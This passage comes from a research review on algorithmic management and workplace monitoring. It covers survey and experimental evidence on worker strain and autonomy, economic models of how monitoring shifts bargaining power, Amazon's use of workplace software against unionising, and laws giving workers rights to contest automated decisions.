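Both surveys show that what algorithmic management is used for matters more than whether an employer uses it at all. They seem to disagree about direction. In the Joint Research Centre's analysis, direction has the strongest links with lost discretion, while in Eurofound's, task allocation has the weakest link with strain. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the survey questions. A program can give a repair technician a list of jobs but let him decide how to do each one and how long to take. Eurofound's question about task allocation would count him, but the strongest links that Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani found are with control over method and pace, which he still has. Task allocation is also associated with more interaction with colleagues, which may provide some of the support that protects against strain.

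The conflicting findings on monitoring are harder to reconcile. Eurofound found that performance monitoring had the most consistent links with poor health and well-being, whereas Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found no significant harm from the office form, which combines monitoring and evaluation. One possible explanation is that people under the office form have the highest average pay of any group in the AIM-WORK classification, and many work in finance or professional services. If monitoring does most damage in jobs that are already strained, it may do little harm to a well-paid analyst and much more to a call-centre agent. Both can fall under the office form, so the group average could hide harm to the agent. Researchers could test this by splitting the office group by job strain, and the results would be more useful to regulators than another group-wide average.

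*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), another analysis of AIM-WORK, found the harmful associations almost exclusively in central and eastern EU countries, and generally neutral results in western countries. This could be another reason why EU-wide averages are so small. If the effect were 0.2 standard deviations for a fifth of workers and zero for the rest, the average would be 0.04.

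The same paper attributes the difference to labour market institutions. Germany offers some support for this, since it has a large manufacturing sector but little of the physical form. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that works councils may be the reason, citing case studies in which councils limited monitoring. But the German evidence concerns how common the practices are and doesn't show how much harm they do where they exist. Eastern and western workplaces also differ in wages and kinds of jobs, and people in different countries may answer questions about stress differently. Worker representation also doesn't simply keep the software out, since Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found slightly more algorithmic management in workplaces with a union after adjusting for country, industry, occupation and firm size.

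The three Joint Research Centre papers use the same survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Like Eurofound's report, they rely on a one-time survey.

### How much monitoring changes satisfaction and stress

The 2022 meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues covers a much wider range of studies, combining 233 results from 70 independent samples, including laboratory experiments. Electronic monitoring had an average correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.11 with stress.

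A correlation of −0.10 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in satisfaction. In a hypothetical workplace with 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored people, about 46 of the monitored and 54 of the unmonitored would be more satisfied than the typical worker there. Even so, a difference of eight people in every hundred can matter to an employer with 50,000 staff, especially if monitoring doesn't raise output. Siegel and colleagues found that, on average, it didn't.

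The average may also be too low for real jobs. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects on satisfaction and stress, which is plausible because a student observed for a few minutes has no job to lose. But many of the field studies took place in call centres, where work is unusually standardised, so their larger effects may not apply to other jobs.

Performance targets and feedback seemed to make the effects on workers worse. The result for targets fits Karasek's theory, since targets add demands without adding resources. The result for feedback is more surprising, because employers often present feedback as a benefit. Its effect may depend on whether workers can use it for their own purposes or must act on it to avoid a penalty.

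### Algorithms compared with human supervisors

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) tested whether people react differently to being watched by an algorithm or by a person. In one of their four experiments, 117 people, recruited through an American university, joined a video call and thought up ideas for a theme park. Some believed a research assistant was monitoring them, and the others believed an AI was. After three minutes, both groups received a written message telling them to come up with more ideas. The "AI" was an account the researchers had created for the call, so the experiment isolates the effect of believing that a machine is watching.

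On a seven-point scale, people who thought AI was watching rated their autonomy at 3.91, compared with 4.61 for those monitored by the assistant. The AI group also produced about 20% fewer ideas when they then worked alone (6.2 instead of 7.7). An earlier version with 157 students found a 27% drop, but the assistant came in and spoke to the group while the AI sent text, which may have affected the result. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people resist surveillance to regain a sense of control. In support of this, complaints about the monitoring were more common among people who felt less autonomous, but the loss of autonomy didn't explain the drop in ideas.

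In the experiment most relevant to workplaces, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales. Each read that an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback for their development. They then rated their autonomy and intention to quit from 1 to 7.

| Who analyses the calls, and why | Autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
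| Algorithm, to evaluate | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Person, to evaluate | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Algorithm, for development | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Person, for development | 3.03 | 4.55 |

The purpose of the monitoring affected autonomy more than whether an algorithm or a person did it. When the purpose was evaluation, replacing the algorithm with a person raised autonomy by 0.36. Keeping the algorithm but changing the purpose to development raised it by 0.69. When the purpose was development, the difference between the algorithm and the person was small enough to be due to chance.

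This helps to explain why five earlier experiments found the opposite preference. In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021), people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking that involved other people, because they expected less negative judgement and therefore felt more autonomous. Schlund and Zitek argue that those experiments mostly concerned tracking that helps people improve. People may welcome the absence of human judgement when nobody will act on the results, but object to it when the software might misclassify a pause and nobody will hear their explanation.

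An employer can't get this benefit just by calling a system "developmental". The participants had only a description of the system and no time to find out whether it was true. Real agents would notice if coaching scores began to affect their bonuses, and trust could then end up lower than if the employer had admitted the purpose at the start.

In Nikolova's 2026 experiment, 2,172 Dutch adults rated the job of a hypothetical assembly-line worker whose safety was supervised by humans, AI or both. Compared with human supervision, AI alone lowered the worker's expected job satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations and the expected meaningfulness of the work by 0.11. Combining AI with human supervisors lowered them by 0.12 and 0.11, respectively. The largest of these effects is roughly a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale.

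Respondents thought the AI systems would be just as effective as people but would show less respect for workers' privacy and dignity. The experiment is good evidence that even protective monitoring makes people think less of a job. It is much weaker evidence about strain, and Nikolova didn't measure autonomy. Respondents also rated the job as less useful to society under AI, although its product hadn't changed. They may have been expressing a general dislike of AI supervision instead of judging each feature separately.

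For comparison, Nikolova cites a study by Giuntella and colleagues (2025), which found that working with AI lowered German workers' job satisfaction by about 0.05 standard deviations, a third of her estimate. That study is mostly about using AI rather than being supervised by it, but it followed people in real jobs.

### Scored calls and spoken instructions

Call centres combine most of the practices linked to strain. In AIM-WORK, 32% of call-centre workers said software ranks them against colleagues, compared with 12% of all workers. Software set the pace for 15% of them (5% of all workers) and allocated work based on customer ratings for 16% (4% of all workers). Only 69 respondents worked in call centres, so the 32% could easily be off by 11 points in either direction.

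AI scoring changes an agent's job partly because bad calls can no longer go unnoticed. Suppose an agent takes 800 calls a month, ten of which go badly, and a supervisor listens to five at random. The supervisor has about a 6% chance of hearing at least one bad call. Software that scores every call scores all ten bad ones, so the agent can never relax on the assumption that nobody is listening.

Yet scoring every call can also be fairer. If a bad call happens to be one of the five a supervisor hears in a month, it makes up a fifth of the agent's score, whereas all ten of her bad calls make up just over 1% of a score based on all 800. Whether full coverage increases strain therefore probably depends on how the employer uses the scores. Averaging them over the month protects the agent from an unlucky sample, but if the employer sends an alert after every low-scoring call, she gets ten alerts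 a month.

Some of the agents whom Pannini and Benassi surveyed in Britain also saw their scores drop without explanation. An agent who knows that long silences lower her score can decide whether to fill them, but one who doesn't know the rule has to watch everything she does, including her tone of voice. Automated estimates of emotion may be especially tiring because they make sounding cheerful a measured task.

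A picker with a headset assistant might hear a shelf number, walk there, read a check code aloud and immediately hear the next number. The headset leaves her hands free and saves her from searching for items, but it also fixes the order of her work, records the seconds between instructions and leaves no natural pause. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani link lost discretion most strongly to this combination of direction and pace. The employer could restore some discretion with a small change, such as having the assistant wait until she asks for the next item, or letting her hear the next five and choose the order.

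An older review by the think tank Bruegel supports this distinction. According to World Commerce Review's summary, *The impact of AI on the nature and quality of jobs*, algorithmic management tends to affect workers more negatively when the software prescribes what they do than when it supports them. By this standard, a script that an agent must read would tend to be worse for her than a suggested reply she can ignore, even if the same language model writes both.

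### Gaming the measure and working around instructions

Workers sometimes resist these systems. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, such as doing less work than agreed or wasting the employer's resources. This is about as small as the effects on satisfaction and stress, but employers intend monitoring to reduce such behaviour. The correlation may partly reflect employers introducing monitoring where they already had these problems.

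Schlund and Zitek asked 107 people to recall being monitored by AI and by a person, and to say whether they had wanted to criticise the monitoring, avoid it, game it or move to an organisation without it. The average score for wanting to resist in these ways was 3.54 out of 7 for AI and 2.93 for a person. Both are below the midpoint, so the typical reaction was mild.

Workers can game a monitoring system by changing the record without changing the work, like the employees in an earlier section who tapped a key now and then while reading. Gaming can also make the work worse. If a scoring system rewards agents for saying a customer's name three times, they will do so even when the caller finds it annoying. Some people suppress their normal behaviour. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who said she tried "to become like a mannequin" when software monitored her exams. This kind of compliance takes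 effort and probably adds to strain, even though it looks like good conduct in the data.

van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, argue that whether workers comply with surveillance, alter it or resist it depends heavily on decontextualisation, which means judging behaviour without regard to its circumstances. Their evidence comes from three rounds of a survey of 435 European online workers, according to a listing of *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025). This fits the invented pace tracker from the start, which couldn't distinguish a blocked aisle from a rest. A worker who can enter a reason for a gap has less need to disguise it.

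Workers and managers sometimes have to work around an instruction to do the job well. The Gap managers who overrode their scheduling software did so to give staff steadier hours, and the factory workers who hid their methods were faster than the official procedure allowed. Frequent overrides of the same instruction often mean that the instruction is wrong, and an employer who treats every deviation as misconduct will lose this information.

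Besides comparing the score with untracked measures such as repeat calls, an assessor can look for a cluster of results just above a threshold. If a bonus starts at 85 points and far more agents score 85 than 84, some are managing their scores to reach it, though possibly through extra effort in the last week of the month.

### When software gives workers more say

Some workers gain autonomy from software. Nikolova cites a 2024 survey of nearly 5,000 British employees by Soffia and colleagues, in which people exposed to AI software reported more autonomy and more meaningful work, but also more job insecurity. However, people can be exposed to AI software without being managed by it, and employers may give the newest tools to people who already have a lot of freedom. The Nairobi minibus drivers who preferred to keep their trackers are a clearer case, because the monitoring itself made owners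 trust them more.

Software can also replace a supervisor who plays favourites. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* lists more consistent and objective decisions as a potential benefit, and the Alibaba warehouse workers considered their assignments fairer when they came from a machine. A worker who no longer has to please a supervisor to get a decent shift may well feel freer, even if she has no say over the shift the software gives her.

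But consistency is only an advantage if the rule is fair. A scoring model that marks people down for their accent can harm agents across the whole company, whereas a supervisor who does so harms only one team. An employer can test the claim that software has removed bias by having several supervisors and the software rate the same sample of calls with the agents' identities hidden. If the supervisors disagree widely, their ratings were probably unreliable before the software was introduced. If the software scores one group of agents lower on calls that the supervisors consider equally good, the employer may have replaced several people's biases with a single bias that is harder to escape.

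## How monitoring shifts bargaining power

A worker's power to bargain for better terms depends on what she and her employer would each lose if she left, and monitoring can change both losses. The central argument, which economists developed long before today's tracking software, is that an employer who can see effort more clearly will pay less for it.

### What it costs an employer not to see effort

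Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, model an employer who can't always tell whether staff are working. If a worker could immediately find an equally good job, she would lose nothing by being dismissed and would have no reason to make an effort. The employer therefore pays extra to make the job worth keeping.

Let J be how much better off a worker is with the job than without it. Someone who shirks saves the cost of effort, e, but the employer detects shirking at a rate q and dismisses her, which costs her J. She will work if

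q × J ≥ e

The size of J depends on the wage, w. While employed, a worker who makes an effort is better off than an unemployed person by w − e − b, where b is income when unemployed. That advantage counts for less if unemployed people quickly find new jobs (at rate a), if jobs often end for ordinary reasons (at rate s), or if people care less about the future (the discount rate r). The result is

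J = (w − e − b) ÷ (a + s + r)

Combining the two gives the lowest wage at which people will work:

w = b + e + (e/q)(a + s + r)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is $10 an hour, e is $2, and a + s + r equals 1 a year. If q is 0.5, a shirker lasts two years on average and the employer has to pay 10 + 2 + 4 = $16. A tracker that doubles q to 1 cuts the wage to 10 + 2 + 2 = $14. The $4 was a premium that the worker received only because her employer couldn't see her effort, and the tracker halves it. She does the same work for $2 an hour less.

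Nobody shirks in either case, so the employer dismisses nobody for shirking. It could truthfully say that nobody had lost a job because of its tracker, even though the tracker had lowered everyone's pay. An assessor who counts only warnings and dismissals would miss the lower pay.

The formula leaves out the possibility that the employer dismisses a diligent worker by mistake. If the employer makes such mistakes, effort protects her less and the job is worth less to her, so the wage has to rise again. Suppose the new tracker leads to mistaken dismissals at a rate of 0.2 a year. Working hard now lowers the dismissal rate by only 0.8, and jobs end more often, so the wage becomes 10 + 2 + (2 ÷ 0.8) × 1.2 = $15. The employer loses half of what it had saved.

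### What happens when employers hire more people

The fall to $14 depends on jobs remaining as hard to find as before. That is a reasonable assumption if only one firm installs a tracker. If every firm does, labour becomes cheaper and employers hire more people. Dismissed workers then find new jobs faster, so employees fear dismissal less and employers have to restore some of the premium.

When the numbers of people losing and finding jobs are equal, a + s equals s ÷ u, where u is the unemployment rate. With s = 0.09, r = 0.1 and 10% unemployment, a + s + r is 1, as in the first example. The outcome then depends on how much hiring increases:

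| | Detection rate q | Unemployment | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trackers | 0.5 | 10% | $16.00 |
| Trackers, no extra hiring | 1 | 10% | $14.00 |
| Trackers, some extra hiring | 1 | 6% | $15.20 |
| Trackers, hiring until the wage recovers | 1 | 4.7% | $16.00 |

In general, Shapiro and Stiglitz find that better detection lowers both wages and unemployment. The last row is an extreme case in which workers gain, because pay is unchanged and jobs are easier to find. Cheaper supervision can therefore help workers as a group even though it removes a premium from those who already had jobs.

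Employers may still monitor more than is good for society as a whole. Part of what a firm saves by monitoring is money it would otherwise have paid its workers, which is a transfer and not a gain to the economy. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that when output is proportional to labour, firms monitor too much and a tax on monitoring would raise total welfare, though they don't claim this holds in every case.

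### Technology that shifts power to employers

In this first model, effort is all or nothing. *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change* (Skott and Guy, 2007) instead lets workers choose how hard to work, and examines what happens when technology improves the monitoring of only one group. Its example is truck drivers. Before the 1980s, employers had only a vague idea of where their drivers were, but satellite tracking later let them find and remove slack in the drivers' schedules. Drivers lost power even though their job required the same skills as before.

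Economists have mostly attributed rising pay inequality since the late 1970s to technology that made skilled workers more productive. Skott and Guy argue that part of it could come from technology that made low-paid workers easier to monitor. This would also explain why work became more intense, which the skill explanation does not.

Their model has two groups of workers who are identical except in how closely the employer can monitor them. The next table shows what happens to both groups when the employer can monitor one of them much more precisely. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a firm can replace one group's work with the other's. The wage and effort units are arbitrary.

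| | Monitored group's wage | Their effort | Their unemployment | Other group's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4.45 | 0.45 | 21% | 4.45 |
| After, elasticity of 1 | 5.73 | 0.72 | 18% | 5.90 |
| After, elasticity of 0.5 | 4.63 | 0.69 | 19% | 6.73 |
| After, elasticity of 0.09 | 2.55 | 0.61 | 25% | 8.11 |

When pickers work harder, the firm gets more picking, as if it had more pickers. If it can use the extra picking in place of other work, it will want to employ pickers and may pay them more. But if each picker needs a fixed amount of planning and transport to support her work, much of the extra picking is useless and its price falls. In the middle case, the monitored group's wage rises by 4% while effort rises by 53%, so pay per unit of effort falls by about a third.

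Skott and Guy consider an elasticity below 1 realistic because estimates for workers with different skills are low. But they chose most of the model's parameters instead of estimating them, so the table shows what could happen and is not a forecast. It still gives a works council good reason to ask whether the employer could sell the extra output if everyone worked faster.

### Reasons the prediction may fail

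Workers do much useful work that is neither required nor recorded, such as telling a colleague about a mislabelled shelf. If they resent a tracker, they can stop doing this work at little risk, which gives them some power that the formula leaves out. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) models this reaction alongside the disciplining effect of monitoring, so monitoring can raise or lower effort overall. The trial by Kala and Lyons partly supports this model, since surveillance did not raise output on average and unexplained decisions about surveillance lowered it.

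Workers may react less strongly to lower ratings and pay when the manager is software. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, 382 people did repeated tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut pay by 40%, but workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer. The researchers attribute this to a weaker emotional response to being judged by AI. If the same happens in lasting jobs, where people have more at stake and more time to discuss their treatment with each other, employers would have less reason to fear losing workers' goodwill.

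Monitoring could also strengthen good workers' bargaining position by showing other employers how well they perform. A picker with two years of excellent scan rates has a better outside option if a rival warehouse can see her record. This depends on who controls the record, and pickers normally can't take the data with them when they leave. Portable records would also show employers which workers had poor scores. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that dismissal carries no stigma, and suggest that workers whom employers already regard as below average have less reputation to protect.

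The jobs that cheaper supervision creates may go to contractors rather than employees. Bajgiran, writing as a law student on the OnLabor blog, argues that firms used to hire people as employees partly because outsiders were hard to supervise. A firm that can track a contractor's every delivery has less need to hire employees. This effect is argued rather than measured, but it is a reason to check what kind of contract the new jobs come with.

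Newer software can also make effort harder to see. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can do a task carefully, which always succeeds, or carelessly, which sometimes does. The employer sees only the result and pays nothing for a failure. Unless the worker has good alternatives, the lowest wage that makes careful work worthwhile is

wage = extra cost of careful work ÷ chance that careless work fails

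Suppose careful work costs the worker $2 more per task than careless work, and careless work fails 20% of the time, so the employer has to pay $10 to get careful work. If an AI assistant makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier, the difference in cost might grow to $3, and the wage would have to rise to $15. The employer may then stop paying for careful work and offer a simpler, worse-paid job instead. Fahn and colleagues show that this can leave the worker worse off and even reduce profit.

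In both their model and the monitoring model, the employer pays extra for effort it can't see. The extra pay shrinks in the monitoring model because the employer sees more, and it can disappear in theirs because the employer gives up on getting the effort. A company that tracks staff closely and gives them AI assistants could have both reasons to pay less.

### Who knows what in a negotiation

Private information about effort or earnings is worth money to the person who has it. Suppose a minibus driver takes in $60 on good days and $40 on bad ones. An owner who can't tell good days from bad has to set a target the driver can meet on a bad day, say $35, so the driver keeps $25 on good days. If the owner could see each day's takings, he or she could demand $55 on good days, leaving the driver $5.

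Economists use the term "informational rent" for what the driver keeps because of his private knowledge. A report capped at $45 a day would let him prove that a day was bad without revealing how good the others were. In a randomised trial described on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, some owners saw such a capped summary and others saw nothing. A union could propose a similar compromise for any tracker, in which the employer sees whether a worker met the standard but not by how much she exceeded it.

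Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer estimate that the Nairobi trackers shifted some of this rent from drivers to owners, though nearly all the drivers still preferred to be tracked.

Conventional employers can learn about more than effort. Bajgiran mentions software that predicts which employees are likely to resign. Suppose two people in a team of ten would leave without a raise of $1 an hour. An employer who can't identify them may raise everyone's pay, which costs $10 an hour. If software identifies them, the raises cost $2 an hour and the other eight get no raise. The two may also get their raise without asking, so their colleagues never hear of it. No study has measured how often this happens. An audit of 500 vendors in Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* suggests that ordinary employers now use software to calculate individual wages. However,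 a list of vendors can't show what happened to anyone's pay.

An employer who alone controls the measure can also use it to avoid paying. Shapiro and Stiglitz discuss this problem with performance bonds, which are deposits that a worker would lose if caught shirking. The employer would have a reason to accuse the worker falsely and keep the money. A large bonus that depends on a secret score creates the same temptation. The British call-centre agents whose pay depended partly on AI scores could not check whether a drop was justified.

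### Knowledge that moves into software

An experienced worker is expensive to lose because she knows things that nobody has written down. Recordings of her work can capture that knowledge and make her less expensive to lose. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025, preliminary draft) reports that firms building customer-service AI often ask for recordings of a company's top performers. The software then passes their methods on to everyone else.

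The effect on pay follows from a standard bargaining formula, in which the two sides split equally whatever they gain by agreeing:

wage = worker's outside option + ½ × (output − worker's outside option − employer's outside option)

Suppose an agent produces $30 an hour, could earn $10 elsewhere, and her employer would earn nothing without her. If they split the $20 gain from her employment equally, her wage is 10 + ½ × 20 = $20. The employer then trains an assistant on her calls that, alone or with a novice, would bring in $12 an hour without her. Her wage falls to 10 + ½ × 8 = $14, although she is as good at her job as before. The assistant may also make her more productive, but her output would have to rise by $12 an hour to bring her wage back to $20.

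The call-centre assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied seems to have spread the good agents' knowledge to other agents. The study's main results concern output and quality, so it is unknown whether this weakened the good agents in wage negotiations.

Workers who understand that employers can train AI on monitoring data may keep their knowledge to themselves. Cullen and colleagues showed 1,039 American workers one of two videos about what AI can do at work, only one of which explained this use of monitoring data. Among people with useful information in private messages or AI prompts, those who saw that video were 6.38% less willing to share any of it with their employer. They were also 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring individual work. These are survey answers, so they show a change in attitude, not how much people would withhold on the job.

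In the model that accompanies the survey, withholding can hurt everyone. It lowers output immediately and makes the AI system worse, and under some conditions even the employer would do better to promise never to train AI on the data.

The workers' favourite remedy, supported by 70% of those asked, was a right for each person to sell her own data. According to the model, this could backfire. Suppose two agents know the same things, and recordings of either would be enough to build an assistant worth $12 an hour. Once the employer has one agent's data, the other's adds nothing, so neither can hold out for a good price. In this extreme case the workers get none of the gain. If they own the data together, the employer can't build the assistant unless both agree, so they can bargain over the whole $12. The model ignores disagreements within the group, which could be serious if some members know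 much more than others.

*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) makes nine policy proposals, including intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. The same problem would arise if these rights belonged to individuals whose knowledge overlaps.

A field trial now under way at a large consulting firm may provide better evidence. Cullen registered it in *Creating AI Coworkers*, and it runs from July 2026 to July 2027. Employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and a random half receive recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so. The firm also randomises whether it combines similar agents, which comes close to the case of two workers with overlapping knowledge. The trial should show what makes people share their knowledge, but the effect of sharing on their pay may take longer to measure.

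### Amazon's campaign in Bessemer

Software can also make it harder for workers to organise and bargain as a group. The most detailed study is *Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025) by Teke Wiggin, a sociologist at Northwestern University. He examined Amazon's campaign against a union at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, using documents from the federal labour board and dozens of interviews with workers.

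According to Boguslaw (2025) in *The American Prospect*, Amazon used the devices that direct and discipline workers to send them anti-union messages and ask questions that workers believed were meant to reveal their sympathies. At compulsory anti-union meetings, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. Amazon sent more messages through an app that workers couldn't simply ignore, because they needed it for shift changes, overtime offers and pay records. Wiggin also describes a company programme that monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private.

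Amazon also made the work easier for a time. It enforced quotas less strictly, stopped automatic dismissals for missing them, and sent human-resources managers onto the floor to answer complaints about an automated system. Wiggin calls this "algorithmic slack-cutting". Workers benefited, which suggests that the threat of a union gave them some bargaining power. But the company could easily tighten the rules again after the vote.

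The workers rejected the union in 2021 by 1,798 votes to 738. This one result can't show that the system of surveillance and discipline is highly effective, though Boguslaw takes it as proof. Amazon also relied on older methods, including signs and flyers posted even in toilet stalls, according to New Labor Forum's *It'll Take a Movement* (2021). Workers at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse in New York, voted for a union in 2022. Wiggin's interviews and documents are good evidence of what Amazon did and how workers experienced it. To estimate how many votes Amazon's methods changed, a researcher would have to compare many campaigns in which employers used them to different degrees.

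Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, extend the evidence to Starbucks and Boston University. They reviewed 142 documents on the three employers and found several ways in which ordinary workplace software can weaken a union:

- Amazon combined staff turnover, complaints and safety violations to rank Whole Foods stores by their risk of unionising, which let it act before organisers had built support.
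- Employers used scheduling software to move union supporters to other stores.
- During a strike at Boston University, the teaching software gave the university access to much of the strikers' course material, which made them easier to replace.

In the last case, the knowledge problem affects organising. A strike works because the employer can't do without the strikers, and stored records of their work make the employer less dependent on them.

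Reiber and colleagues deliberately left out employers' statements, and the lead author took part in organising at Boston University. Their study therefore catalogues methods from one side of the dispute and can't show how common they are. EPIC, an American privacy group that campaigns against the practice, concedes in *Who's Got the Power* (2026) that the practice can be hard to identify. A shift change that separates two organisers may look the same in the records as one that covers for illness.

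### Workers who pool data or act together

Individual resistance to monitoring seldom changes the terms of a job, and a worker who defeats her own tracker gains nothing for her colleagues. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), based on Reddit posts and interviews, finds that workers complain to each other and use technical tricks against surveillance, but that these tactics offer limited protection.

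Pooling data can show workers things that none of them could see alone. When Shipt changed its pay formula, a shopper whose earnings fell couldn't tell whether the cause was the new formula or bad luck. Calacci and Pentland's audit used workers' screenshots to measure the change across many shoppers, which turned a private suspicion into a shared grievance.

Pooled data can also correct workers' mistakes. The Colorado drivers in the FairFare project greatly overestimated Uber's share of fares, and a union that used their guess in negotiations would have lost credibility. But both projects, like the British study of dynamic pricing, needed researchers to process the data, which limits how often workers can repeat them on their own.

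Other tools help workers share information about the people who hire them. Reiber and colleagues mention Turkopticon, where workers on Amazon's online task marketplace review the people who post tasks, and Dynamo, which gave them a place to plan collective action.

Drivers can also influence an app directly, for instance by logging off together so that it registers a shortage and raises fares. But each driver does best by logging back on while the others stay off. In a hypothetical case where a fare rises from $15 to $25 while 50 drivers wait, the first to return earns an extra $10, and the surge fades as others follow. Such action is easiest where drivers know each other and can see who logs back on early, such as in an airport car park.

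Platforms can learn from these tactics. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 37 managers of delivery platforms to find out whether workers' resistance strengthens the systems they resist. Once a trick has worked, the company has a record of how drivers did it. The company learns nothing new from published pay data, though, because it already knows what it pays.

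### How to measure bargaining power

Bargaining power can't be observed directly, but one way labour economists estimate it is by measuring rent-sharing, the part of a firm's extra earnings that reaches its workers. Suppose a rise in export prices adds $1,000 per worker to a firm's earnings and pay rises by $100, so workers receive 10% of the gain. If they receive only 5% of a similar gain after the firm installs monitoring software, their position has probably weakened. The comparison works only if the extra earnings come from something other than the software, since software that raises output would change both earnings and pay.

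Researchers can also measure how readily workers quit when pay falls. In the textbook model of an employer with power over wages,

wage = value of the worker's output × ε ÷ (1 + ε)

where ε is the percentage by which the workforce eventually shrinks if the employer cuts pay by 1%. A worker who produces $25 an hour earns $20 if ε is 4, but about $16.70 if ε is 2. Workers who can't easily leave get a smaller share of what they produce.

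This measure can mislead when monitoring changes. In the Shapiro–Stiglitz example, the tracker halved what a worker would lose by leaving, so she might quit more readily after a pay cut. A researcher who looked only at quits would conclude that she had gained bargaining power, even though her wage had fallen. Researchers need to look at quits together with pay, particularly the pay of new recruits, because employers can lower starting wages more easily than they can cut the wages of existing workers.

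Union election results are easy to find but miss most of what matters. They leave out any campaign that an employer uses software to stop before a vote. Winning a vote also does not guarantee better terms, and the workers at JFK8 still had no contract when Reiber and colleagues wrote. Better figures would include the number of petitions for an election, the share that reach a vote, and the time from a victory to a first contract.

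Researchers have applied almost none of these measures to algorithmic management. Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, warned that companies were using AI to gain power over workers, but acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial. More recent work has added theory, surveys and case studies, but apparently no estimate of how a monitoring system changes rent-sharing or how strongly quits respond to pay.

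The nearest test is a study of working hours, *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025), which used time diaries from more than 124,000 Americans between 2004 and 2023. Among occupations that people could do from home, hours rose more after the 2020 shift to remote work in those with greater exposure to AI monitoring. The increase in hours linked to AI in general, not specifically to monitoring, was larger where a few employers dominated local hiring, as one would expect if workers there had less power to refuse.

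But the study measures exposure by comparing job descriptions with patents, so it doesn't show whether workers' employers had installed the software. The pandemic also changed remote jobs in many other ways. Wages were higher in occupations more exposed to AI, which doesn't fit the idea that employers took all the gains, though it could reflect higher productivity from AI tools unrelated to monitoring.

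Employers' records would allow a more direct test. If a firm introduces a tracker at different sites on different dates, researchers could use methods for staggered rollouts to compare starting pay, raises and quits before and after. They could also use the records to check whether what Wiggin describes at Bessemer is common. If warnings for missed quotas fall after workers petition for a union and rise again after the vote, the size of the fall would measure how much workers gained from the threat of a union.

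## Rights to contest or refuse an automated decision

An employer with sole control of a score can use it against a worker who cannot check it. Legislators, courts and unions have tried to correct this with rights that range from being told about a system to keeping it out of the workplace. The table lists these rights from weakest to strongest, with one example of each.

| Right | Example | Who holds it | What triggers it | What happens meanwhile |
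|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be told | California's warehouse quota law | Each warehouse worker | Being hired into a job with a quota | The quota applies |
| To an explanation | The EU's data protection law | Anyone subject to a fully automated decision | Her request | The decision stands |
| To human review | The EU's Platform Work Directive | Each platform worker | Her request | The decision stands, but the platform must answer within two weeks |
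| To opt out | California's privacy rules | Each worker at a covered business | Her request | The business must stop using the system on her within 15 business days |
| To collective consultation | The Platform Work Directive | Workers' representatives | A plan to introduce or substantially change a system | The platform must consult, then may go ahead |
| To co-determination | Germany's Works Constitution Act | The works council | A plan to use a device that can monitor staff | The employer may not use it without an agreement or a ruling |
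| To be free of a practice altogether | The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work | Every worker, without asking | Any use of the system | The use is illegal from the start |

The order does not reliably show how much each right protects people in practice. For example, German co-determination exists only where staff have elected a works council, and California's opt-out has wide exceptions.

### Warehouse quota laws

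California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, was the first American law on warehouse quotas. It applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state's warehouses. These employers must give each worker a written description of her quota and what may happen if she misses it. A worker who believes a quota has kept her from taking breaks or working safely can ask for her own speed data from the last 90 days.

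The law also bars employers from disciplining anyone for missing an undisclosed quota, or a quota that leaves no time for meals, rest or the toilet.

In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying that it has no fixed quotas and judges workers over a long period against the rest of their site. A right to be told the standard is weaker when workers are ranked against each other. If software flags the slowest 5% each week, nobody can know in advance how fast she must work to avoid being flagged. The employer could still disclose the rule and the previous week's cut-off, so that workers would know roughly what rate they need.

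New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. Minnesota's goes further by requiring the state to investigate a warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. This protects workers who are afraid to complain, but it depends on employers recording injuries honestly.

There seems to be no published estimate of these laws' effect on injury rates. Amazon's rate has fallen since 2019, but the figure is national and the fall began before any of the laws, so it doesn't show whether they reduced injuries. Researchers could use the federal injury logs to compare California warehouses just above the 100-worker threshold with those just below it, before and after 2022. They would have to exclude large chains, because the law also covers their small warehouses.

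### What counts as an explanation

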